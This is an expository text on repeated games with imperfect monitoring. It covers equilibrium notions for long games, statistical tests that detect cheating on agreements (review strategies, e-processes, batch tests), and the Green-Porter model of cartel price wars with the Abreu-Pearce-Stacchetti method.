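A player's average payoff may never settle down after she deviates. Suppose that she earns 0 for 10 rounds, 2 for the next 1,000, 0 for the next 100,000, and so on in ever longer blocks. Her average is about 1.98 after the second block and 0.02 after the third, and it keeps swinging between values near 0 and near 2. Whether she has gained by deviating depends on how one measures the result. Lehrer considers four kinds of equilibrium:

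- In an upper equilibrium, a deviation counts as profitable if the highest level to which the average keeps returning is above the equilibrium payoff.
- In a lower equilibrium, it counts as profitable only if even the lowest such level is above the equilibrium payoff.
- In a Banach equilibrium, a fixed linear rule assigns every sequence of payoffs a number between these two levels.
- In a uniform equilibrium, no deviation gains more than a small margin in any sufficiently long game, and the margin can be as small as one likes.

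The uniform notion is the most demanding and the lower one the most lenient. Lehrer's *Correlated Equilibria in Two-Player Repeated Games with Nonobservable Actions* studies players with general signals who receive private advice from a neutral device. In that setting, the upper, uniform and Banach notions lead to the same payoffs, but the lower one in general allows more. It makes no difference whether the device gives its advice once before the game or keeps giving it during play.

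A lower equilibrium can sustain more payoffs because the two players' gains from deviating can be measured at different dates. Player 1 may have no profitable undetectable deviation on average up to round 1,000, while player 2 has none up to round 100,000. The equilibrium payoff is then an average of payoffs from action pairs at which player 1 has no such deviation, and also an average of payoffs from action pairs at which player 2 has none, but the two sets of pairs may differ.

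With observable payoffs this no longer matters. Let x be such a payoff, and take the pairs that give x and are safe from player 1. Let player 2 replace each of his actions with his best undetectable alternative. Player 1's payoff stays the same whatever she plays, so she has no new reason to deviate, and player 2 is at least as well off. This gives a payoff A from pairs in D that equals x for player 1 and is at least as high for player 2. Reversing the roles gives a payoff B that equals x for player 2 and is at least as high for player 1. For a third payoff, Z, let both players minmax each other and then make the same kind of replacement. Neither can earn more than her minmax payoff, so Z is no better than x for either of them.

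The payoff x must lie in the triangle between A, B and Z. For example, if x = (2, 2), A = (2, 3), B = (4, 2) and Z = (1, 0), then x is 4/7 of A plus 1/7 of B plus 2/7 of Z. So x is an average of payoffs from pairs in D, and the players can sustain it even in a uniform equilibrium. All four notions therefore give the same payoffs. The same argument applies to the payoffs that a mediator can support, so a mediator adds nothing in the first two rows of the table.

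### Long games with an end

Uniform equilibria also describe long games that end. Hillas and Liu, following Mertens, Sorin and Zamir, prove that a payoff is a uniform equilibrium payoff if and only if it is the limit of payoffs from ε-equilibria of finitely repeated games, with ε shrinking to zero along the sequence of games. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε per round by deviating.

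In the prisoner's dilemma, this small tolerance makes cooperation sustainable under action monitoring. With 100 known rounds, the only exact equilibrium payoff is (1, 1). If both players use grim trigger, the best deviation is to defect in the last round, which gains 1 in total, or 0.01 per round. Cooperation is therefore a near-equilibrium with ε = 0.01, and with a million rounds ε falls to a millionth. So (3, 3) is a uniform equilibrium payoff, although it is not an exact equilibrium payoff in any finite version of the game.

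The players combine the near-equilibria into one strategy for an endless game by repeating the first many times, then the second many times, and so on, starting afresh each time. They repeat each one until the next one's game is short compared with all the play before it. A punishment ends when the players start afresh, but the games become longer without limit, and so do the punishments.

Every uniform equilibrium is also a near-equilibrium of the discounted game if the discount factor δ is close enough to 1. In 2011, Renault and Tomala thought that every equilibrium payoff of a discounted game is probably also a uniform equilibrium payoff, but they knew of no proof.

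### Punishments that a player would carry out

All these results concern Nash equilibrium, in which players can make threats they would not want to carry out. Subgame perfection requires the players' strategies to be an equilibrium after every history, including after a deviation, so an undetectable deviation can undermine the punishment as well as the agreement. Contou-Carrère and Tomala (2010), in *Finitely repeated games with semi-standard monitoring*, analyse this for pure strategies when everyone sees only which group each player's action belongs to.

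In one of their games, player 1 has four actions, and the others see only whether she chose from the first two or the last two. Her fourth action punishes player 2 most harshly, limiting him to a payoff of at most 1. But whatever player 2 does, either player 1 prefers her third action to the fourth or player 2 has a profitable undetectable deviation. The fourth action therefore cannot be part of any subgame-perfect equilibrium, even as a punishment. The harshest remaining punishment lets player 2 earn 2, so every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives him at least 2.

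Payoff monitoring removes this problem when there are two players. If the punisher switches to an equivalent action that she likes better, the punishment is just as harsh. She may still prefer an action that the other player can detect, and the players then need some way to deter her from taking it.

### What is unknown without a mediator

Lehrer's theorem characterizes the equilibrium payoffs of two infinitely patient players who see their exact payoffs. For general signals, where a player may not know her own payoff, Renault and Tomala characterized the equilibrium payoffs only for games with a mediator. Without one, even the case in which one of two players sees nothing was unsolved when they wrote in 2011.

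One difficulty is that signals can partly replace a mediator. Renault and Tomala adapt an example by Mailath, Matthews and Sekiguchi, in which two players play the following game twice.

| | l | m | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **M** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **B** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, each player chooses each action with probability 1/3 and earns 1 on average. After the first round, both see "bad" if they earned 0 and "good" otherwise. If the signal is good, they repeat their actions. If player 1 played T, she then knows that player 2 is equally likely to play m or r. She expects 3/2 from T, 1 from M and 1/2 from B, so she is willing to repeat T. Over the two rounds each player averages 7/6, more than in the single-round equilibrium. If the players saw their exact payoffs, a 2 or a 1 would reveal the other's action,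 and one of them would want to switch.

*Internal correlation in repeated games* (1992) solves the class of games in which the two players either both learn exactly what happened or both learn nothing, depending on their actions. If at least one pair of actions reveals what happened, the players can reach on their own every payoff that they could reach with private advice from a neutral device.

Another difficulty is that a player may accept a lower payoff now to learn something he can use later. Suppose player 1 sees nothing. She calls heads or tails at random in each odd round and repeats her call in the next round. Player 2 can either guess her call, which earns him 3 if he is right and 0 if he is wrong but doesn't tell him which, or look at it, which earns him 1. In a single round he would guess and earn 3/2 on average. But if he looks in odd rounds and guesses in even ones, he averages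 2. If player 1 earns 10 whenever he looks and 0 otherwise, she averages 5, although she can neither see whether he looks nor punish him if he doesn't.

A test that compares his actions one round at a time would rule this out, because he always does better in the current round by guessing than by looking. The complication is harmless when players observe their own payoffs, because a player who sees nothing then earns the same whatever the other does. It therefore does not matter to her whether he learns.

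## How can players test statistically whether an agreement is being kept?

When an agreement calls for mixed actions, or when luck affects payoffs, no single round proves that a partner has broken it. A player has to run a hypothesis test on a long record. Her null hypothesis is that her partner plays the agreed strategy, including its random part. If the record would be too unlikely under that hypothesis, she rejects it and starts to punish. Capitaine and colleagues point to two institutions that already work like this. Auditors form an expectation of a firm's accounts and investigate figures that are statistically inconsistent with it. The World Anti-Doping Agency's Athlete Biological Passport tracks an athlete's biological markers over time, and sanctions follow when the accumulated evidence makes clean behaviour unlikely enough.

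Such a test can raise a false alarm or miss a real deviation (a Type II error). In the earlier example, players agreed to defect with probability 1/10 and punish after three or more defections in ten rounds. A partner who defects half the time passes that test only about 5 times in 100, but one who defects in a fifth of the rounds, twice as often as agreed, passes 68 times in 100. A longer record reduces both kinds of error but gives a partner more time to cheat before anyone punishes him. If the players count over 100 rounds and punish after 16 or more defections, an honest partner fails 4 times in 100 instead of 7, and the one who defects twice as often as agreed passes only 13 times in 100.

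### Forgiving anyone with a reasonable record

*An Optimal Conviction Policy for Offenses* (Rubinstein, 1979) models this problem as a game between society and a person who may, for example, leave some income off his tax return. He can offend deliberately or take care, but even with care he offends by accident with probability α. Society sees whether the offence happened but not why. Society's payoff is listed first.

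| | Society forgives offences | Society punishes offences |
|---|---|---|
| **He takes care, no accident** | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| **He takes care, accident** | 3, 4 | 1, 1 |
| **He offends deliberately** | 2, 4 | between 1 and 3, 2 |

Suppose a person who takes care still offends by accident one time in ten. If society forgave offences in a single round, he would offend deliberately and earn 4, leaving society with 2. Society therefore punishes every offence, so he takes care and averages 2.8, while society averages 3.7. Both would do better, averaging 3.1 and 3.9, if he took care and society forgave his accidents.

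Repetition makes this possible. In Rubinstein's policy, society punishes a new offence after t rounds only if the share of past rounds with an offence is above

α + √(2kα(1 − α) ln ln t / t),

where k is any number above 1. With α = 0.1 and k = 1.1, the limit is about 12% after 1,000 rounds and 10.07% after a million. The law of the iterated logarithm describes how far the average of a random sequence strays from its mean in the long run. It implies that a careful person goes over this limit only finitely many times, so his punishments do not lower his long-run average.

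The tolerance has to shrink over time, but not too fast. If society always allowed one percentage point above the accident rate, a person could offend deliberately in an extra 0.5% of rounds, and society would punish him only finitely often. If it allowed nothing above the accident rate, it would punish even a careful person infinitely often. With the right tolerance, taking care is his best response, and society cannot do better by announcing any other policy. Society doesn't need to discover every offence. If it discovers half, it compares the record with half the accident rate.

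This limit still lets him commit about 20 extra offences in the first 1,000 rounds and about 720 in the first million. They make no difference to a player who cares only about his long-run average payoff, but a player who discounts the future would want to commit them as early as possible.

Insurers use a similar policy when they offer discounts to clients with few past claims. Rubinstein and Yaari (1983), in *Repeated Insurance Contracts and Moral Hazard*, argue that these discounts let insurer and client counteract moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else bears the loss.

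### Reviews at fixed intervals

Roy Radner applied the idea to a principal who hires an agent for a task. The agent's effort is the probability that the task succeeds, and the principal sees only success or failure. Because the agent dislikes risk, an efficient contract pays him the same wage whatever happens, but in a single round a fixed wage gives him no reason to work. Radner (1981), in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship*, showed that efficient arrangements can come close to equilibrium if the relationship lasts a long but finite time. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, found exact equilibria for endless relationships in which both sides discount the future.

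His solution is a review strategy. For R rounds, the principal pays the fixed wage regardless of the results, then counts the successes. If the agreed effort is â, the agent passes the review with at least Râ − B successes, where B is a margin of error. A new review then begins, but if the agent failed, both sides first play M rounds as they would in the one-round game.

Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance that an honest agent fails. It states that a random total lies B or more from its mean with probability at most its variance divided by B², which here gives

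Râ(1 − â)/B².

Radner lets B grow faster than the square root of R, so that this chance goes to zero, but more slowly than R, so that the margin per round becomes negligible. Suppose â = 0.8 and B = R^(3/4). In a review of 10,000 rounds, the agent needs 7,000 successes, and an honest agent fails with probability at most 0.16%. In a review of 100 million rounds, he needs 79 million successes, and the probability is at most 0.0016%.

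Chebyshev's inequality gives a very loose bound because it holds for any distribution. In the review of 10,000 rounds, the number of successes has a standard deviation of only 40, so a margin of 100 would fail an honest agent about 6 times in 1,000 and leave much less room for shirking.

An agent can shirk through an entire review, so his possible gain is proportional to the review's length, R, and Radner makes the penalty's length, M, proportional to R as well. Long penalties use up few rounds if honest agents rarely fail. If M is 2R and an honest agent fails 0.6% of reviews, the two sides spend only about 1.2% of all rounds in the penalty phase. The principal also needs a reason to keep paying. Once the agent has enough successes to pass, he can shirk without failing the review, and the principal would like to stop paying him. In the equilibrium, the agent responds to a missed wage by acting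 only in his immediate interest for the rest of the review and for some time after it.

In *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) conclude that the best review length is of the order of 1/(1 − δ), or about 100 rounds for δ = 0.99 and 10,000 for δ = 0.9999. A longer review measures effort more precisely, but the chance that any one round decides the result falls in proportion to 1/√R, where R is the number of rounds in the review. The penalty can't make up for this without limit, because it can't take away more than the agent's whole future is worth, which is about 1/(1 − δ) rounds of payoffs. If the other constants in the calculation equal 1, the pass mark at the best length can lie about 1.7 standard deviations below the honest average for δ = 0.99 and 2.7 for δ = 0.9999. An honest agent then fails about 5% of the shorter reviews and 0.3% of the longer ones.

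Without discounting, the rule can be even simpler. Cho (1995), in *On the complexity of repeated principal agent games*, considers an agent who may work on several projects. The players reduce the whole history to one weighted sum of public results and act according to whether it has crossed a single threshold. With this rule, they can reach virtually every payoff in the folk theorem.

### Blocks that grow

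Radner notes that players who do not discount the future can use longer and longer reviews. Lehrer's proof for two players who see only their own payoffs works in a similar way. It has to support every payoff in his theorem, including those that call for mixed actions, so each player must test a whole distribution of signals.

1. The players divide the game into super-blocks, and each super-block into blocks of equal length. Both become longer as the game goes on.
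2. Within a block, each player draws her action independently in every round from the agreed mixture. She also gives a small probability to her other actions, because one of them may be the only one that would reveal a certain deviation.
3. At the end of the block, she sorts the rounds by the action she took. For each action, she compares how often she received each payoff with how often she should have received it.
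4. If any frequency is off by more than a tolerance η, she minmaxes the other player until the end of the super-block.
5. When the next super-block begins, both players discard the record and start afresh.

By Chebyshev's inequality, the frequency of a signal over L rounds differs from its expected value by η or more with probability at most 1/(4Lη²). Suppose that a super-block has 10 blocks of 10,000 rounds and the tolerance is 0.1. An honest player then fails a given block with probability at most 0.25%, and any block in the super-block with probability at most 2.5%. In a later super-block with 100 blocks of 100 million rounds and a tolerance of 0.01, the second figure is at most 0.25%. (These numbers are for a single frequency. A player who checks several has to add up the errors.)

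The tests also work against a player who varies his behaviour within a block. He doesn't know which action the other player is drawing in the current round, so he cannot time his cheating according to what she can see. Chebyshev's inequality doesn't require his choices in different rounds to be independent, so the observed frequencies will almost certainly be close to those that his average behaviour produces. If he passes, his average behaviour must therefore have been nearly indistinguishable from the agreed mixture. In an agreement that Lehrer's theorem allows, such behaviour gains him almost nothing, as long as he also has to answer questions about what he should have learned.

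The fresh start limits the damage from a false alarm, but it also lets players cheat safely in the last block of each super-block, because no rounds remain in which to punish them. The number of blocks per super-block therefore has to grow. A player who cheats in every last block does so in 10% of rounds when there are 10 blocks and in 1% when there are 100. The players also have to repeat each super-block many times before moving on to a longer one, as they do when they combine near-equilibria of finite games. With both precautions, the gain from cheating shrinks to zero in the long run. But a player who discounts the future may care mostly about the early super-blocks, where the tests are weakest.

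### Test-then-Punish

Capitaine and colleagues apply these ideas to players who discount the future and see every action but not the probabilities with which it was chosen. The agreed mixed actions give each player an average payoff v. After every round, everyone runs the same test on the public record, once for each player. As soon as any test rejects its null hypothesis, all players switch permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. Because they all see the same record, they switch in the same round. They don't need to know who cheated, because the punishment is the same whoever it was.

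The strategy works with any test that meets two conditions.

- False alarms are rare. If N players all keep the agreement, the test for each of them ever rejects with probability at most γ/N. The probability of ever punishing by mistake is then at most γ.
- Significant deviations come to light. If a player's actual mixture shifts at least ε of probability away from the agreed one, the average time until punishment is at most some finite number of rounds τ.

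The second condition excludes smaller deviations because players gain little from them. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a player who shifts by less than ε gains at most ε per round.

To see what testing costs, compare two of their theorems. If players could observe the probabilities themselves, the grim-trigger condition δ ≥ (b − v)/(b − n) would apply, where b is now a player's highest payoff in the stage game and n her payoff in the Nash equilibrium that serves as punishment. If they see only actions, the condition becomes

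δ^τ ≥ (b − (1 − γ)v)/(b − n).

Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma agree to cooperate with probability 0.9 each, which gives each an average payoff of 2.8. With b = 4 and n = 1, the first condition requires δ ≥ 0.4. If they accept a 10% chance of ever punishing by mistake, the right side of the second condition is 0.49. The second condition then requires δ ≥ 0.49 if detection takes one round, δ ≥ 0.93 if it takes 10 rounds, and δ ≥ 0.993 if it takes 100 rounds.

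The second theorem's conclusion is also weaker. A player's average payoff lies between (1 − γ)v and v, and the strategies form only an approximate equilibrium, in which someone may gain up to ε + γ by deviating. In both theorems, the punishment is a Nash equilibrium, so the theorems cover only agreements that give everyone at least as much as that equilibrium does. That equilibrium gives exactly the minmax payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, but it may give more in other games, and then the theorems leave out some individually rational payoffs.

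### Adding up evidence round by round

The first test that Capitaine and colleagues propose uses an e-process, a running measure of the evidence against the null hypothesis. It is like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets against the hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, the gambler's wealth does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/γ is at most γ. This bound holds for the entire infinite game, so players can check the evidence after every round without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

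Each player keeps a running measure of the evidence that their partner is breaking the agreement. After each of the partner's actions, the player multiplies this evidence by the probability they would have predicted for that action from the partner's past record, then divides it by the action's probability under the agreement. To calculate the predicted probability, the player adds 1 to the number of times the partner has taken the action and divides by the number of past rounds plus the number of possible actions. The player punishes when the evidence reaches N/γ, where N is the number of players. With two players and γ = 0.1, this threshold is 20.

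Suppose that a partner who should cooperate with probability 0.9 cooperates once and then defects three times. Before the first round, each action has a predicted probability of 1/2, so his cooperation multiplies the evidence by 0.5/0.9, to 0.56. The first defection multiplies it by (1/3)/0.1, to 1.9. The next two raise it to 9.3 and then 55.6, which is above the threshold of 20, so the players punish him. An honest partner would produce this sequence about once in 1,100 games. The test also rejects a partner who cooperates too often, because the null hypothesis specifies an exact probability. If he cooperated 69 times in a row from the start, the evidence would pass 20.

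Capitaine and colleagues prove that the average detection time is at most 10 ln(1/γ)/ε² plus a term that grows like 1/ε⁵. For a partner who cooperates half of the time, ε is 0.4, and with γ = 0.1 the first term alone is about 144 rounds. Actual detection is much faster, and on a typical path the evidence against such a partner reaches 20 after about 8 rounds.

But this holds only if he cheats from the start. If he first keeps the agreement for 1,000 rounds, his good record dominates the predictions, and each new defection adds little evidence. He can then cooperate half of the time for about 95 rounds before the evidence reaches 20. The result therefore covers only stationary deviations, where a player chooses a different mixture at the beginning and never changes it. For the same reason, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium but not a subgame-perfect one, because after some histories a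 player would want to start cheating.

### Testing one batch at a time

The second test divides the game into batches of L rounds. After each batch, the players compare how often each player took each action in that batch with the agreed probabilities. If the differences add up to η or more, the players punish forever. A player can no longer use a good record in earlier batches to hide a deviation, so the test works against every kind of deviation. The strategies are also approximately subgame-perfect, except after a small share of histories.

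In return, the players lose the guarantee against false alarms. Since the error rate per batch never falls, there is probability 1 that honest players who mix will eventually punish each other. Capitaine and colleagues suggest that players who care about fairness or dislike risk might prefer the first test.

| | Evidence from the whole record | One batch at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Deviations covered | Only a fixed mixture from the start | Any |
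| Type of equilibrium | Approximate Nash | Approximately subgame-perfect, except after a few histories |
| Wrongful punishment | Never happens, with probability at least 1 − γ | Certain in the end |
| Delay before punishment | A finite number of rounds on average | Up to the end of the batch, if the deviation is large enough to fail the test |

A false alarm is certain to happen eventually, but how much that matters depends on when. For two players with two actions each and an approximation error of 0.1, the formulas of Capitaine and colleagues require batches of about 1.1 million rounds, with at most a 3 in a billion chance of a false alarm per batch. The players must be so patient that they expect the game to last between 180 and 360 million rounds, or a few hundred batches. In that time they will almost certainly not punish by mistake. Most real relationships can't meet this patience requirement,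 though the numbers come from a proof that wasn't designed to find the shortest possible batch.

All these results assume that players see actions. Capitaine and colleagues mention payoff monitoring as an extension for future work, remarking that if players saw realised payoffs, they could directly test whether undetected cheating had brought someone too large a gain. Their appendix describes an e-process for running totals of noisy numbers that might help in games where players do not observe utilities.

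However, a player can test for such a gain only if she sees the suspect's payoff. If she sees only her own payoff, she can test only whether she has lost, so she would miss a player who gains without hurting her, such as one who secretly replaces L with R in the game from the previous section. When payoffs are private, the players also lack the common record that lets them all switch to punishment in the same round.

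### The same cheating, seen through actions and through results

The following calculation, which is an illustration and not a result from the literature, shows how much longer a test takes when a player sees results instead of actions. Her partner has agreed to cooperate with probability 0.9 but does so with probability 0.5. She gets a good result with probability 0.8 after he cooperates and 0.3 after he defects. The probability of a good result is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 if he keeps the agreement and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55 if he cheats.

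Suppose she knows how he would cheat. After each round, she multiplies her evidence of cheating by the probability of what she saw if he is cheating, divided by its probability if he is honest. If she sees actions, a defection multiplies the evidence by 0.5/0.1 = 5 and a cooperation by 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. If she sees only results, a bad one multiplies it by just 0.45/0.25 = 1.8 and a good one by 0.55/0.75 = 0.73.

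Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and natural logarithms measure the evidence in nats. While he cheats, the average gain in evidence per round is

- from actions: 0.5 ln 5 + 0.5 ln 0.56 = 0.51 nats;
- from results: 0.45 ln 1.8 + 0.55 ln 0.73 = 0.094 nats.

To keep the chance of ever accusing an honest partner below 5%, she waits until the evidence reaches 20 (ln 20 = 3.0 nats). That typically takes roughly 6 rounds if she monitors actions and 32 if she monitors results, though luck can make either wait much shorter or longer.

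The delay determines how patient the players must be. If each player runs such a test on the other, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%, as in the earlier example with an average payoff of 2.8. The condition δ^τ ≥ 0.49 then requires δ ≥ 0.89 when they test actions and δ ≥ 0.978 when they test results. This means the players must expect the relationship to last at least about 9 rounds if they test actions and about 46 if they test results.

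The test takes even longer with more players. With ten players and the same 10% overall chance of a false alarm, the evidence against each player has to reach 100 instead of 20. That takes about 9 rounds when players monitor actions and 49 when they monitor results.

### Cheating a little

A player who knows the test can make his cheating harder to detect by cheating less. Suppose he agreed to cooperate with probability 0.9 in a prisoner's dilemma where each extra defection gains him 1. If he cooperates with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, he gains 0.1 per round instead of 0.4, but he leaves much less evidence.

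| Probability of cooperation (agreed: 0.9) | What she sees | Evidence per round, in nats | Rounds until ln 20 | His total gain by then | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Actions | 0.51 | 6 | 2.3 | δ ≥ 0.89 |
| 0.5 | Results | 0.094 | 32 | 13 | δ ≥ 0.978 |
| 0.8 | Actions | 0.044 | 67 | 6.7 | δ ≥ 0.990 |
| 0.8 | Results | 0.0064 | 468 | 47 | δ ≥ 0.998 |

For small deviations, halving the amount of cheating halves the gain per round but cuts the evidence per round to about a quarter. A player who cheats a quarter as much can therefore gain about three times as much before the other player catches him. No test can catch every tiny deviation in a reasonable time, so Capitaine and colleagues settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which players may gain a little by deviating. Rubinstein and Lehrer avoid this by letting the test's tolerance shrink over time, which works because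 their players don't discount the future.

### Choosing when to cheat

A batch test counts actions but ignores their order. Suppose a player may defect in about 10 rounds out of 100, each defection gains him 1, and δ = 0.99. If he defects at random as agreed, his defections gain him about 6.3 in present value. If he uses all ten in the first ten rounds, they gain him 9.6, and he still passes the test. Capitaine and colleagues include this reordering in their bound on undetected gains, η + 3(1 − δ^L). The second term is small only if the batch length L is short compared with the players' horizon, while false alarms are rare only if L is long, so both can be small only if the players are very patient.

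In Radner's reviews, the agent can adjust his effort to his score. An honest agent who succeeds 80% of the time and needs 7,000 successes in 10,000 rounds will typically have them after 8,750 rounds, and then has no reason to work for the remaining 1,250. He also has no reason to keep working if bad luck puts the quota out of reach. Radner suggests giving the agent a share of the proceeds from successes beyond the quota, and making the penalty longer the further the agent falls short. He thinks these changes would make the arrangement more efficient, but does not know whether they would make it as efficient as possible.

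Another option is to hide the score from the players, so that they can neither coast after good luck nor give up after bad luck. Sugaya and Wolitzky compare how quickly the shortfall from full efficiency disappears, as players become more patient, in games where everyone sees the signals and in games where only a mediator sees them and privately recommends actions. When the number of actions is finite and the signals can be used to tell the players apart, secrecy can reduce the shortfall by at most a factor of the order of √(−ln(1 − δ)), which is about 2 for δ = 0.99 and 3 for δ = 0.9999. When everyone sees the signals, the shortfall is of the order of √(1 − δ), so it becomes about ten times smaller between those two values of δ. Very patient players therefore gain far more from patience than from secrecy.

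## What does punishment cost when the common signal is a noisy outcome?

When all players see the same signal, such as a market price, they can start and end a punishment together. But if the signal is noisy, they will sometimes punish each other for bad luck, which lowers everyone's payoffs.

### A cartel that sees only the price

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study firms that agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm chooses its output in secret, and all firms see the same market price. That price is the one their total output would normally fetch, multiplied by a random demand factor that averages 1. The factor changes from round to round, and nobody observes it.

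Suppose two firms have no production costs, and the price averages 12 minus their total output. If each produces 3, the price averages 6 and each firm earns 18, which maximizes their combined profit. But if one firm produces 3, the other does best by producing 4.5, which earns it 20.25. In the Cournot equilibrium of the one-round game, each produces 4 and earns 16.

In Green and Porter's model, firms agree on a trigger price. They produce 3 each until the market price falls below the trigger, then produce 4 each for a fixed number of rounds, regardless of the price. After this price war they return to 3.

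A firm that produces more than 3 earns more today but raises the risk of a war. In an example from Green and Porter, a round is a week, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5% of cooperative weeks, and a war lasts ten weeks. With these figures, cooperation lasts 40 weeks on average, so wars start about once a year and the firms spend a fifth of their time fighting. A patient firm that earns 18 a week in cooperation and 16 in war averages 0.8 × 18 + 0.2 × 16 = 17.6. Each war costs it 1.6 a week relative to this average, or 16 over the ten weeks.

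Near an output of 3, extra output earns a firm 3 per unit. To deter the firm from producing more, extra output must raise the weekly probability of war by at least 3/16, or about 0.19, per unit. An extra tenth of a unit would have to raise that probability from 2.5% to about 4.4%. If the price reacts too weakly to cause that increase, the firms need a longer war, a different trigger or a less ambitious agreement. Green and Porter point out that the output that maximizes the industry's profit may not be sustainable at all.

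The general formula is similar. If a firm earns π in cooperative rounds and c in a war, and cooperation sets off a war with probability F per round, its average payoff is

c + (π − c)/(1 + FD), where D = δ + δ² + … + δ^(T−1).

Here T − 1 is the length of the war in rounds, and D is the same length with later rounds discounted.

### Why the war happens when nobody has cheated

In this equilibrium, no firm ever cheats. Every firm can work out that its rivals do best by producing the agreed amount, so when the price is low, it concludes that demand was weak. The firms still respond to the low price by starting a price war.

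The firms cannot keep cooperating without the threat of a price war. If they ignored low prices, producing more would carry no risk, and each firm would do so from the start. During a war, no firm gains by cutting its output alone, because an output of 4 is the best response to a rival who produces 4. The firms would gain together by calling off a single war, but if they expected to call off every war, each would again produce more from the start.

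In models without random demand, the threat of a price war is enough to deter cheating, so price wars never happen. In Green and Porter's model, they happen even when a cartel is working as intended. Green and Porter used this contrast to challenge economists who had taken sudden drops in price, followed by sudden recoveries, as signs that a cartel kept falling apart. Some of those economists had concluded that the authorities had no need to intervene. Green and Porter thought their model fitted American railways in the 1880s well.

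### The cost of a false alarm

The same reasoning gives a simple formula for any game where the common signal is either good or bad and a bad one hurts all players equally. Let π be each player's payoff per round when everyone cooperates, and let g be the gain from cheating once. The signal is bad with probability p if everyone cooperates and with a higher probability q if one player cheats. Let v be the average payoff from the whole arrangement, and let L be the amount by which a bad signal lowers each player's continuation payoff, which is the average payoff she can expect from the next round onwards.

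A player cooperates if her gain from cheating is no larger than the extra loss she expects:

(1 − δ)g ≤ δ(q − p)L.

Since honest players also suffer L, they should choose the smallest L that satisfies this condition, which makes δL equal to (1 − δ)g/(q − p). The average payoff from cooperating is

v = (1 − δ)π + δ(v − pL).

Substituting for δL and dividing by 1 − δ gives

v = π − gp/(q − p).

With π = 2, g = 1, p = 0.1, q = 0.5 and a stage-game equilibrium worth 0 as the punishment, the best payoff is 2 − 0.1/0.4 = 1.75, so false alarms reduce each player's payoff by 0.25 per round. If cheating raises the probability of a bad signal only to 0.2, the best payoff falls to 1, half the value of cooperation. Under action monitoring, p = 0 and q = 1, and nothing is lost because players who keep the agreement never carry out the punishment.

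The loss from punishment can also be written as g/(q/p − 1), so it depends only on the temptation g and the ratio q/p, which is how many times as likely the bad signal is after cheating as under cooperation. This ratio is five in the first example and two in the second. If a signal never occurs under cooperation, punishing it causes no loss, however rarely it occurs after cheating.

In the cartel example, a firm can cheat by any amount, so the gain and the change in probability are rates per unit of output. The formula then gives 0.025 × 3/0.1875 = 0.4, which is the difference between 18 and 17.6.

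To deter cheating, a bad signal must impose a loss on each player equivalent to g/(q − p) = 2.5 in current payoff. Bad signals still occur in one round out of ten when players are honest, so each player loses an average of 0.25 per round. This average loss is the same whether δ is 0.6 or 0.999, because the formula does not include patience.

Patience matters only for whether the players can make the punishment harsh enough. The largest punishment takes away their whole future payoff, v − 0 = 1.75 per round, so they need 1.75δ ≥ 2.5(1 − δ), or δ of at least about 0.59. When q is 0.2, the punishment after a bad signal has to be worth 10 in current payoff and the players have only 1 per round to lose, so δ has to be at least about 0.91. A less informative signal therefore lowers the payoff from cooperation and requires more patient players.

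### Future payoffs as rewards and penalties

The derivation treats the entire future as a single number that rises or falls with the signal. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti turned this idea into a general method for strategies in which each player's choice depends only on past public signals, not on her own past actions. Such strategies form a perfect public equilibrium if they are still an equilibrium after every public record. Because all players see the same signals, they always agree on which phase of the arrangement they are in.

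Any such equilibrium payoff v splits into two parts:

v = (1 − δ) × (payoff this round) + δ × (expected continuation payoff).

The continuation payoff after each signal must be an equilibrium payoff, or the players would not carry out the promise or threat. In each round, the players' problem is then like writing a one-round contract, with continuation payoffs in place of money transfers.

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, call their central result self-generation. Suppose the players have a list of payoffs, and they can produce each one with actions from which nobody wants to deviate this round and with continuation payoffs from the same list. Then every payoff on the list is an equilibrium payoff, because they can repeat the step forever. In the example with q = 0.5 and δ = 10/17 (about 0.59), the list needs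 only two entries, 0 and 1.75:

- The players produce 0 by playing the stage equilibrium now and continuing with 0.
- They produce 1.75 by cooperating now, then continuing with 1.75 after a good signal and 0 after a bad one. This gives 7/17 × 2 + 10/17 × 0.9 × 1.75 = 1.75.

A player who cheats in the second case also gets 1.75 (7/17 × 3 + 10/17 × 0.5 × 1.75), so she gains nothing.

The method can also find the best payoff without guessing the strategies. It starts with a number that is certainly high enough, such as 2, and calculates the most the players could get today if they could promise each other up to 2 from tomorrow. With δ = 0.9, this is 1.975. If they can promise only 1.975, they get 1.953 today, and so on. After 50 steps the number has fallen to 1.751, and it settles at 1.75. Abreu and colleagues give a procedure of this kind for the whole set of equilibrium payoffs. They also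 prove that the set never shrinks as the players become more patient. In this example, its upper end stays at 1.75.

This limits what the reviews from the previous section can achieve here. Counting bad signals over 1,000 rounds before deciding whether to punish would make false alarms rare, but players see every signal as it arrives. After each round they know whether punishment has become more likely, and that change must be large enough to motivate effort in that round. Since no continuation payoff can exceed the best one, the average penalty is at least as large as before. With the same pure actions and equal treatment of all players, no review can raise the payoff above 1.75.

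Restricting players to the public record can make them worse off, as Kandori and Obara found in some games, but in the voting game from the first section it rules out bad outcomes. *Discounted and Finitely Repeated Minority Games with Public Signals* (Renault, Scarlatti and Scarsini, 2007) studies this game, in which a lone voter earns one euro and everyone learns only the winner. With three players, public strategies produce only averages of the one-round equilibria, which always pay the players at least 3/4 of a euro in total. If each player may also use her memory of her own votes, patient players can get close to every feasible payoff, including one where nobody earns anything. They do this with strategies in which each player responds to a suspicious result by repeating her own first vote forever, and the others cannot predict that vote from the public record.

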